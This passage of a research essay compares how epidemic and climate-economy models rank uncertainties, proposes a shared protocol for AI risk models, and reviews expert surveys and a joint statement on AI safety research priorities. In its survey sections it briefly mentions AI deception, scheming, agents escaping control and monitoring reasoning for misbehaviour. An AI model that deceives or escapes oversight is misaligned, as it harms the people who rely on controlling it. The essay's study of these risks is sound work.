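A follow-up paper, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019), used the same 37 models to rank uncertainty about the disease (which model was right) and uncertainty about how much each intervention could achieve for a given amount of money. It considered three interventions (for community transmission, hospitals and funerals), each with three possible relationships between spending and effect, giving 27 combinations. The table shows how much officials could reduce expected cases by resolving each uncertainty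 before choosing.

| Budget | Expected cases without new information | Learning the right disease model | Learning what money can achieve | Learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,829 | 10.1% | 11.3% | 18.7% |
| Medium | 881 | 33.6% | 13.1% | 41.5% |
| High | 621 | 52.6% | 4.8% | 57.3% |

The two kinds of research are about equally useful with a low budget, but with a high budget, research on the disease is worth about 11 times as much as the other kind. So two governments that accepted the same models and gave them the same weights could still rank the research differently because one had more to spend.

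### When a few models are enough

Running many models takes a lot of work. The groups in the COVID-19 study reported a median of 64 hours each, and one reported 1,000. In *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?*, Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024) tried to find out when a few models would be enough. They built a large family of simple models, drew small sets from it at random, and measured how often the models in a set agreed.

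Each model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered or immune (R):

dS/dt = −(1 − d) × β × S × I / N − v × S

dI/dt = (1 − d) × β × S × I / N − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I + v × S

Here β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Measures such as masks reduce transmission by a proportion d, and vaccination makes a proportion v of susceptible people immune each day.

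Wade-Malone and colleagues varied β from 0.75 to 1.25 and γ from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, which produced 2,091 models with R₀ between 1.5 and 12.5. Every model starts with five infected people out of 1,000 and runs for 50 days. The choice is between masks and similar measures, which cut transmission by 30%, and vaccinating about 1% of susceptible people a day.

Whether masks or vaccination prevents more infections depends on the disease. If β is 1 and people recover in five days on average, there are 961 infections with masks and 919 with vaccination. Each case infects so many others that cutting transmission by 30% with masks still leaves nearly everyone infected. If β is 1.15 and recovery takes two and a half days, there are 797 infections with masks and 847 with vaccination.

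When the researchers drew six models at random, at least four favoured the same intervention 68% of the time. At least four agreed on the size of an uncontrolled outbreak to within 20 infections only 18% of the time, and to within 50 infections half the time. Wade-Malone and colleagues take this as a sign that a small set of models may be more reliable for ranking interventions than for predicting outbreak size.

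The 68% is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only two interventions, six coin tosses would give at least four matching results 69% of the time. The family of models must be split almost evenly between masks and vaccination, so the agreement within a random set is about what chance would produce.

The same problem affects their other measure, Kendall's W, which extends rank correlation to any number of rankings. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. With m models and n options, add up the ranks that each option receives, take the difference between each total and the average total, and square and sum the differences:

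W = 12 × (sum of squared differences) / (m² × (n³ − n))

In their worked example, four models rank four options, and the rank totals are 8, 7, 15 and 10. The average total is 10, so the squared differences from the average add up to 38 and W is 0.475. This equals an average Spearman correlation of 0.30 between pairs of models. With so few models, chance would produce at least this much agreement about one time in eight.

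For random sets of the simulated models, W averaged 0.8. But the rankings included a third option, doing nothing, which came last in every model. That alone guarantees a W of at least 0.75, even if half the models rank masks first and half rank vaccination first. When Wade-Malone and colleagues left that option out, the average fell to 0.19. Similarly, much of the agreement between concerned and sceptical forecasters of AI risk disappeared when the comparison excluded the six questions that neither group valued.

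The simulations are more informative about the conditions in which models agree:

- **The models have similar inputs.** When β and γ were within 0.1 of a randomly chosen model's values, W averaged 0.75 for the two interventions alone. Evidence about the disease had already removed most of the disagreement.
- **One option is far better.** If masks and similar measures cut transmission by only 10%, vaccinating at least 0.5% of susceptible people a day was best in every model.
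- **The goal favours one option.** When the aim was to keep the peak of infections low, masks were best in almost all the models.

Among models with R₀ between 3 and 4, 45% of pairs disagreed about which intervention was better. But the choice mattered little there, because the two interventions never differed by more than 44 infections, compared with up to 250 across the whole family. Disagreement about order is less worrying if it occurs mainly where the options are almost equally good.

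Officials need more models when the decision depends on a number. In the COVID-19 study, the median peak in hospitalisations was similar whether the county stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But the combined models gave a 34% chance that hospitalisations would exceed the county's 200 beds if it reopened, compared with 11% if it stayed closed. Officials could not have relied on a single model for that comparison, because individual models usually captured less than half of the combined uncertainty.

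### Rankings in real projections

Wade-Malone and colleagues also examined 14 rounds of projections that modelling teams made for US officials between 2021 and 2022. In each round, four to nine models projected hospitalisations under four scenarios, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or less dangerous variant. Each round covered 52 locations, giving 728 sets of projections in total.

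On average, differences between models accounted for 72% of the variation in the projections, and differences between scenarios for 23%. The models still ranked the scenarios fairly consistently. More than half agreed on the rank of any given scenario in over 90% of the sets. At least three-quarters agreed on the rank of the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios in about 70% of sets, but on the rank of the two in between in only 33% to 37%.

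The researchers tested how much of this was chance by generating random projections that kept each scenario's range but broke the link between one model's projections for different scenarios. In 77% of the real sets, W was higher than in at least 90% of the random ones. This is better evidence than the simulations. It also fits the earlier point that a common scale factor leaves a ranking unchanged.

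Agreement was somewhat weaker in later rounds, when teams had to consider new variants and fading immunity as well as vaccination. The researchers suggest that the early scenarios had a more obvious order. Few people would need a model to know that more vaccination is better than less when most of the population is susceptible.

Rankings may also settle sooner than projections as evidence comes in. *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* tracked the rankings of control measures week by week through foot-and-mouth outbreaks in the UK in 2001 and Japan in 2010. According to *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, it became clear fairly early how the measures compared, while projections of total damage still differed greatly.

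### What does not carry over to AI risk

Most of these studies rank interventions, while a research funder needs a ranking of uncertainties. If every model ranks the same intervention first, as in the example with safer burials, learning which model is right would not change that choice. Agreement among AI risk models that companies should, say, strengthen outside testing would help a government decide what to do, but it would not help a funder choose between studying alignment and studying takeoff speed.

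The Ebola studies rank uncertainties, but they calculate one ranking from all 37 models together. They don't show whether epidemiologists who trusted different models would rank the uncertainties in the same order. Their ranking also depends on giving the models equal weight. People who disagree strongly about AI risk would not accept equal weights, because much of their disagreement is about how much weight each model deserves.

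Epidemic models also share a mechanism. In nearly all of them, infected people infect susceptible people, and most interventions work by slowing that process. Li and colleagues (2017) checked how strongly R₀ responded to the quantity that each intervention changes in the eight full Ebola models, and the order matched the ranking of the interventions themselves. AI risk models have no common quantity like R₀. Carlsmith's six steps, the four layers of safety and the models of takeoff describe different processes.

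Epidemic models' estimates of size also differ less than estimates of AI risk do. The uncontrolled outbreaks in Wade-Malone and colleagues' simulations ranged from 583 infections to nearly 1,000, less than a twofold difference. Even the 54-fold range for Ebola is about a third of the gap between the medians of the concerned and sceptical groups, and tiny compared with the gap between Carlsmith's highest and lowest reviewers.

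Epidemiologists can also check their models against real outbreaks, whereas AI risk modellers have no comparable set of outcomes to use. Shea and colleagues found 84 US counties of similar size that had kept restrictions in place. The median county reported 48 deaths over the six months, with the middle half between 27 and 71. The combined models had projected a median of 73, with the middle half between 12 and 228. This was a good result for projections made early in a new pandemic, but it tested only the size of the outbreak under one option, not the ranking of all four.

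Without such checks, it is harder to tell whether the models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. Shared errors are a problem even for models that researchers test every week. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the errors of COVID-19 forecasting models were highly correlated. The combined forecast had 66% of the error of a simple baseline, barely better than the 67% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, they would have largely cancelled out. The AI timelines models share authors and assumptions, so their agreement may also reflect shared errors.

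A closer test for AI would rank the uncertainties within each model separately and then compare the rankings, as economists have done with models of climate change. Epidemiologists have methods for the first step. In *A decision-theoretic framework for uncertainty quantification in epidemiological modelling*, Steyn, Mills and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the expected loss from making an estimate with incomplete information, which lets them calculate how much new data should reduce it. In one example, 10 of 100 people tested in a town are infected, and testing another 100 would be expected to halve the variance of the estimated infection rate. But their method covers only uncertainty within a chosen model, so it can't show whether the same data would rank first under a rival model.

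## Climate-economy models and their leading uncertainties

A climate-economy model, or integrated assessment model, links the world economy to the climate. It usually uses population and economic growth to project carbon dioxide emissions, then calculates the resulting warming. Some models also estimate the economic damage from warming, and economists use these to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. They also use them to calculate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

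Research teams have run the same sensitivity analysis on several climate-economy models, so their uncertainty rankings are much easier to compare than those of AI risk models.

### One design for six emissions models

*Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues, 2017) measured how the same five inputs affect carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in six models. The inputs were population, income per person, energy intensity (the energy used per dollar of output), the availability of fossil fuels, and the development of low-carbon energy. The modelling teams started from a "middle of the road" scenario and moved the inputs towards either a richer, more efficient world or a poorer, more fragmented one.

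Changing one input at a time can give a misleading ranking of the inputs because they interact. Suppose emissions are 100 units and are proportional to income times energy intensity. A 20% rise in income alone adds 20 units. If energy intensity has already fallen by 20%, the same rise adds only 16, from 80 to 96.

Marangoni and colleagues calculated each input's effect on its own and its total effect, which includes its interactions with the other inputs. To find the total effect, they compared a run that changed all five inputs with a run that changed only the other four. The efficient world's higher incomes raised emissions up to 2050 by a median of 8% when nothing else changed, but by 5% when the other four inputs changed too.

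The table gives the median total effects without any climate policy, as percentage changes in emissions.

| Input | Efficient world, 2010–2050 | Efficient world, 2050–2090 | Fragmented world, 2010–2050 | Fragmented world, 2050–2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy intensity | −10 | −21 | +9 | +24 |
| Income per person | +5 | +12 | −9 | −44 |
| Fossil fuel availability | −2 | −5 | +4 | +17 |
| Low-carbon energy | −2 | −4 | +2 | +4 |
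| Population | −1 | −5 | 0 | +1 |

The teams repeated all the runs with a rising carbon price, which makes eight comparisons in all. Energy intensity and income have the two largest median effects in every comparison. Energy intensity ranks first in all four comparisons for the efficient world, while income ranks first in three of the four for the fragmented world and ties for first in the other. The rankings below the top two change more. After 2050, the carbon price cuts the median effect of fossil fuel availability to 1% or less in both worlds and puts population third.

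Medians can hide disagreement between models, but the published ranges show that some rankings are the same in all six. In the fragmented world after 2050, income changes emissions by at least 35% in every model. The effect is at most 21% for fossil fuels, 11% for low-carbon energy and 8% for population, so income outranks those three in every model. The same is true with the carbon price. The effect of energy intensity ranges from 4% to 44%, so it is much smaller than the effect of income in at least one model. Before 2050, without a carbon price, the ranges show only that both leading inputs outrank population in every model.

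Some of this agreement comes from the study design. The teams used common projections of population and income, and aligned energy use per dollar across the models. Since emissions depend roughly on the product of these quantities, this limited how much the models' results could differ on their effects. Population ranks low before 2050 largely because the scenarios' population projections hardly differ by then. When Marangoni and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the change in the input, the rankings changed slightly, and fossil fuels and technology became more important.

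### Uncertain inputs and differences between models

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) in six models. Each team ran its model with five values of each input, giving 125 combinations. The researchers fitted simple equations to the results and used them to simulate a million draws from probability distributions they had developed separately.

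Gillingham and colleagues ranked the inputs by widening each one's distribution in turn. The table shows the percentage rise in the standard deviation of each output in 2100 for every 1% increase in the standard deviation of the input.

| Input | Emissions | Temperature | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 1.12 | 0.57 | 1.60 |
| Climate sensitivity | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Population growth | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

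Productivity growth is the most important uncertainty for all three outputs, but the second most important depends on the output. These figures are averages across models, so they don't show whether every model ranks the uncertainties in the same order. The order could well differ between models for temperature, because adding 1°C to climate sensitivity raises the temperature in 2100 by almost 1°C in the most responsive model and by about 0.4°C in the least responsive.

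Productivity growth matters so much because small differences compound. Its standard deviation is 1.12 percentage points a year, and if productivity grew that much faster until 2100, people would be about 2.7 times as rich. Population growth has a standard deviation of 0.22 points a year, and the same one-deviation increase would make the population only about 22% larger. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the 1.12-point figure, which comes from a survey of 13 economists. Gillingham and colleagues call long-run productivity growth the least carefully studied of their three inputs.

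Marangoni and colleagues' study shares only one model, WITCH, with this one, and it varied only two of the same quantities. Both studies found that economic growth matters more than population.

Gillingham and colleagues also compared uncertainty about the inputs with the differences between models. For temperature in 2100, the standard deviation of the models' averages is 26% of the total standard deviation (about 7% of the variance). Treating the spread between models as the whole uncertainty would therefore underestimate the standard deviation almost fourfold. The social cost of carbon is the exception, at 80% of the standard deviation (64% of the variance).

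This probably understates how much the form of a model matters. The six central projections are very similar, and Gillingham and colleagues suspect that modellers had revised them after earlier comparisons. The researchers also left uncertainty about damage from warming out of the ranking, because half the models didn't include damage. That uncertainty is a major source of disagreement about the social cost of carbon. The three models that do include damage give median costs of $18, $15 and $2 a ton, and the $2 figure comes from a different damage function, the equation that converts warming into economic loss.

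### What economists thought was worth learning

In the 1990s, two pairs of economists calculated how much climate research would be worth for making decisions. The first pair, Peck and Teisberg, used a model called CETA. Their *Summary of global warming uncertainties and the value of information* (1994) ranks learning the cost of warming almost as highly as learning its extent. Resolving these uncertainties would be worth a lot compared with research budgets at the time.

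Their later paper, *Uncertainty and the value of information with stochastic losses from global warming*, gives an example of such a calculation. Three inputs each take a high or a low value, which makes eight possible states of the world. The economists find the best policy for each state and the best policy for someone who doesn't know which state is real.

In *What Is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?* (1997), William Nordhaus and David Popp used a model called PRICE and found that the most important uncertainties were the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions. They found that resolving these two would provide about 75% of the value of better knowledge, and that getting the answers sooner was worth $1–2 billion for each year gained.

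Both studies therefore rank the harm from warming near the top. This makes sense because the best policy cuts emissions until avoiding the next ton would cost as much as the damage it would do. That damage is roughly the warming from a ton multiplied by the harm from each degree, so similar proportional uncertainty about either has a similar effect on the best policy. This could explain why the two uncertainties had nearly equal value in CETA.

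The studies differ on the other leading uncertainty, which is the extent of warming in CETA and the cost of cutting emissions in PRICE. The economists did not follow a common design for which inputs to vary or how widely, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the models or from the ranges. Economic growth dominates most outputs in Gillingham and colleagues' study but is not one of PRICE's two leading uncertainties, perhaps because it changes forecasts more than it changes the best policy.

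The two studies' findings on timing are compatible. Peck and Teisberg saw little benefit in getting answers immediately rather than within about 20 years. At Nordhaus and Popp's rate, getting answers 20 years sooner would be worth $20–40 billion, which is a lot for a research programme but little compared with the world economy.

Both figures assume that governments choose the best available policy while they wait. Peck and Teisberg found that the benefit of early answers could be up to a thousand times greater if early research could prevent a bad policy that politics would otherwise produce. Two people who accept the same climate model could therefore value research very differently if one trusts governments more.

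Newbold and Marten (2014), in *The value of information for integrated assessment models of climate change*, treat damage at low and high temperatures as separate uncertainties. They point out that most empirical studies cover warming of up to 3°C, while some theorists worry about catastrophes at higher temperatures. Two economists who both rank damage as the most important uncertainty could therefore want quite different studies.

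### Goals and discount rates

Within a single model, the policy goal can change which uncertainties matter most. In *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021) built a model with five uncertain inputs, using ranges from published research. When the goal is to stay within a fixed carbon budget, the carbon price depends mostly on the cost of cutting emissions. When the goal is to find the temperature that best balances costs and damage, the damage function accounts for over 50% of the uncertainty.

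In that second case, the response of temperature to emissions accounts for only 2%. In Gillingham and colleagues' study, the closely related climate sensitivity was the second most important input for temperature. The two results measure different things. A more sensitive climate makes the world hotter if emissions follow their usual path, but a government that can adjust its policy will cut emissions further, offsetting much of the extra warming.

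Khabbazan (2022), in *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered*, points out that information can have a negative expected value when policy must meet a fixed temperature target under uncertainty as cheaply as possible. Normally, free information can't reduce the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can ignore it. But if a government must keep a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C, learning that the climate is very sensitive would force it to make much larger emissions cuts, which might be impossible. This kind of analysis doesn't count the damage those cuts avoid as a benefit.

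Discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they come, also affects how the uncertainties rank. van der Wijst and colleagues found that a high discount rate makes the best temperature depend much more on how population and the economy develop. Gillingham and colleagues cite an analysis of a simple model, DICE, in which the discount rate was the most influential input. This makes it harder to use the ranking to choose research, because part of the discount rate is an ethical judgement, which data can't settle, about how much future people's welfare should count.

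In *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014) report that DICE's rankings of uncertainties also vary over time and with the definition of cost and the strategy for controlling emissions. If rankings from one model can differ this much, a difference between two models' published rankings is weak evidence that the models disagree.

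### A common protocol for AI risk models

The climate comparisons worked because every team followed a common protocol, varying the same inputs by the same amounts and reporting the same outputs. AI risk models share few inputs, so their developers could not simply copy this design. Gillingham and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem. Their six models represented technological change too differently to share a productivity input, so the researchers asked each team to adjust its own technology settings until income growth changed by an agreed amount.

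AI researchers could apply the same method to the four large uncertainties that recur in arguments about AI risk. The table shows one possible design.

| Shared input | Agreed change | Ways to make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of powerful AI | Halve or double the time until AI can do all AI research | METR could change how steeply automation rises, and Carlsmith could change the first step's probability |
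| Speed of later improvement | Halve or double the time from then to superintelligence | The AI Futures Project could adjust research taste, and Forethought could adjust the returns to software research |
| Difficulty of alignment | Multiply or divide the odds of failure by three | Carlsmith could change the third step, and Cappelen and colleagues their alignment layer |
| Response of society | Multiply or divide the odds of failure by three | Carlsmith could change the disempowerment step, and Cappelen and colleagues their oversight layer |

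Each team would start from its own estimates, as the climate modellers did. Multiplying the odds keeps every probability between 0% and 100%, whatever the starting estimate. Tripling the odds turns a 40% chance of failure into 67%, and a 0.1% chance into about 0.3%. All teams would then report how much the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date changed.

Marangoni and colleagues' design would keep the work manageable. It needs one starting run, then for each direction a run for each input alone, a run for each set of all but one, and a run with everything changed. For N inputs, that makes:

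Number of runs = 1 + 2 × (2N + 1)

Their five inputs required 23 runs for each climate policy, and four AI inputs would require 19. A forecaster without a computer model could take part by giving 19 conditional probabilities, a modest request compared with the 37 crux questions Rosenberg and colleagues asked.

When a modeller changes one input to a computer model, the others stay fixed unless the modeller changes them too. Forecasters may assume that the inputs change together, so the protocol would have to include instructions to hold the others fixed or to estimate the links between inputs separately.

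The teams should rank the inputs twice, first with the agreed changes and then with their own ranges. If two models give the same order with the agreed changes but different orders with their own ranges, the teams agree about how the inputs affect the risk but disagree about how much people already know. If the orders differ even with the agreed changes, the models work differently.

Many cells in the results would be empty. Carlsmith's argument has no input for the speed of improvement, and the timelines models stop before any catastrophe, so someone would have to add a probability of catastrophe to each of their scenarios. Empty cells should not count as zero, because leaving an uncertainty out of a model is no evidence that the uncertainty is unimportant. Each team should also name the most important uncertainty missing from the shared list, such as the chance of a lasting ban on AI research.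 Otherwise the comparison could leave out a main source of disagreement, as happened with climate damage.

The organisers should publish every model's results, since averages and medians conceal individual rankings. They should also avoid adding inputs that everyone will rank last, which would inflate agreement as the do-nothing option did in the epidemic simulations. To compare decision values as well, they would need to specify the available policies and their costs, and say what governments would do without the research.

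## Agreement on research without agreement on probabilities

People who disagree about AI can name the priorities they share more quickly than they can organise a common protocol. Two opposed groups did this in a joint statement in 2025, and several surveys have asked larger numbers of experts to rank research areas or risks.

### A joint statement by two opposed camps

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *AI 2027*, published the same month, forecast that AI would transform the world within a decade. That July, people from both sides met at a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

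*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk Magazine in November, listed 11 points of agreement, five of them about how AI will develop. Both sides expected AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that the effects would not be normal if anyone deployed strong AGI within a decade. They also thought AI could outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029.

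The other six points are mostly about what to do. Both sides would keep AI from controlling critical systems, require companies to be open about safety and submit to independent audits, and build expertise in government. They would let useful AI spread through the economy, but want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly.

They gave no probability of catastrophe and did not rank their 11 points. They also left out whether to slow AI development, the policy question where their risk estimates would matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Lifland, who signed the joint statement for the *AI 2027* side, has since called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

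Two of the shared items concern what to find out. Both sides want more research on alignment, and they named four areas as examples:

- chain-of-thought monitorability: whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning an AI writes out
- mechanistic interpretability: how an AI's internal computations produce its behaviour
- scalable oversight: how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check
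- the science of generalization: how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations

They also called for metrics that would show early which of their two futures is coming, and said they were developing some together. This is the clearest case of rivals choosing the same question. The answer could change their advice on the policies they dispute, such as a slowdown, but not on the ones they agree on, which they support in either future.

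The metrics will be hard to design, because a metric can only help decide between two forecasts if they predict different results. Both sides expected AI to master the existing benchmarks, so high scores favour neither. They also interpret the scores differently. *AI 2027* treats scores on some tests of AI research skill as important evidence that AI will soon automate that research, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any benchmark score shows how well AI would do the job.

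A better candidate for shared research is how much AI speeds up its own development. *AI 2027* forecasts that this feedback will become very strong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold AI back, but Kapoor and colleagues quote the two as admitting that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both sides therefore have a reason to want studies like METR's investigation of Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor would also need to know whether the faster research produces AI that works reliably outside the laboratory. One reader of the statement suggested testing this by seeing whether AI can learn to handle complex travel bookings from ten examples instead of 10,000.

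Some of the agreement did not last. In 2025 both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that even in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently. A year later, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was about as likely as not to outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. OpenAI's agents had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem by then, so the shared forecast about new science may already have been wrong, depending on whether a mathematical proof counts as new science.

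### A ranking of research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

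- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

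| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests of deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
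| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

The exact order means little with so few raters. If one of the three people who gave the top area full marks for importance had instead answered "neutral", that area would have fallen to sixth. The areas ranked fourth and sixth are safer choices, because more people rated them and their ratings were among the most consistent in the survey.

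The ranking also depends on the size of the grant. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces tied for third on importance but came 44th on promise because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

Because the survey counts any harm above 100 deaths, someone who thinks AI extinction is almost impossible could still rate many areas as important. That makes agreement easier but less informative about extinction. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents about their expertise, job, experience and employer, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Their results therefore can't show whether worried and unworried researchers would fund the same work.

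### A ranking of risks

A larger exercise led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ranked risks instead of research. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel that included staff of AI safety institutes, professors, policymakers and risk managers from large companies. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

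For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe, assuming governments and companies add no further safeguards.

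| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The top five risks are nearly tied on severity, and the 95% confidence intervals for their chances of catastrophic harm all include 17%. The order changes if governments and companies adopt cost-effective safeguards. The chance of catastrophe from competition then falls to 7%, below the 12% for environmental harm.

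Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and 26.8% of experts chose them. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the leading concern got only about twice that share. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity, possibly because experts could choose any risk as a concern but rated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

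A funder can't read research priorities directly from this list, because a risk can be severe but already well understood, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work or how much they would cost. Experts in the survey disagreed most sharply about the chance of catastrophic harm, especially from risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment. The article does not compare the priorities of experts who gave high chances of catastrophe with those of experts who gave low ones, so this survey also leaves the question untested.

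The data are public. If they include individual answers, researchers could group the experts by the average chance of catastrophe each one gave and compare the groups' top three concerns. This would be fairer than comparing severity ratings because every expert chose from the same 24 risks.

### Broad labels and favoured fields

People can endorse the same broad statement while disagreeing about what it implies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views clustered around seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

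The occupational groups show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that researchers should be concerned was 4.71, and industry staff's was 3.71. The groups differed more on whether the risks are overstated, with average agreement of 1.57 and 3.57. Field did not ask which questions the concerned researchers should study, and 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory behind the crux questions about convergent subgoals, or knew only its name.

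Labels for research areas can be just as broad. The joint statement endorses mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but O'Brien and colleagues' respondents ranked validating and applying interpretability methods 13th, with close agreement, and analysing a model's features and circuits 60th, with strong disagreement. Five approaches grouped under scalable oversight ranged from 32nd (having AI systems debate each other) to 69th (training AI on feedback from other AI). Two signatories of the joint statement could both want to fund scalable oversight but disagree about which projects to fund.

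The risks in the MIT exercise also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. One expert may have rated dangerous capabilities highly because of terrorists and another because of AI that escapes control, and the two would probably want different research.

Respondents may also favour their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers in the areas on the list, and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of real opportunities, but we would also expect it if researchers favour their own subjects. Because the responses were anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents rated their own fields higher. Such a bias would change the ranking only if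 it were stronger in some fields than in others, and those fields would then move up.

Fields can also be left out of a ranking because few of their researchers respond. No area of fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy received enough ratings to be included. One of the missing areas was limiting the concentration of power, and the MIT panel put that concentration among its five most severe risks. Another was testing how well AI can do AI research, which could help distinguish between the futures in the joint statement.

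*Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, which may show this bias. Of the respondents (111 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive), 72% put deliberate misuse of AI, such as making biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. But the survey asked about threats to US national security, so the wording of the question may explain the result as well as the respondents' profession does.

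### Whether risk probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond setting priorities without agreed probabilities and argue, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, that governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by combining records of small ones with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

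Good track records would not show whose judgement to trust on extinction risk. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under logarithmic scoring. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion. A test using only rare events would need fewer forecasts, but still far more than anyone has for extinction.

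They also object on political grounds. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so with more than a belief that reasonable people can reject.

The argument also weakens rankings by belief-shift value, because they depend on the same kind of personal probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor still support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, better benchmarks, and studies of how people's work changes when they use AI.

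They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader objected that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Requiring a net benefit even when the risk is negligible would rule out any safeguard that does more good than harm only when the risk is substantial. A government that applied this requirement strictly would have much less use for research into the size of the risk, because a high estimate could never justify such a safeguard.

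### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than one number. Lohn imagines a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, one with a star and two blank. The "Belief" in a star is one in six, because one side is known to have a star. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is four in six. Someone who wants a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides.

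An expert could similarly divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is everything except the second. Lohn converts the shares to a probability with this formula:

Probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

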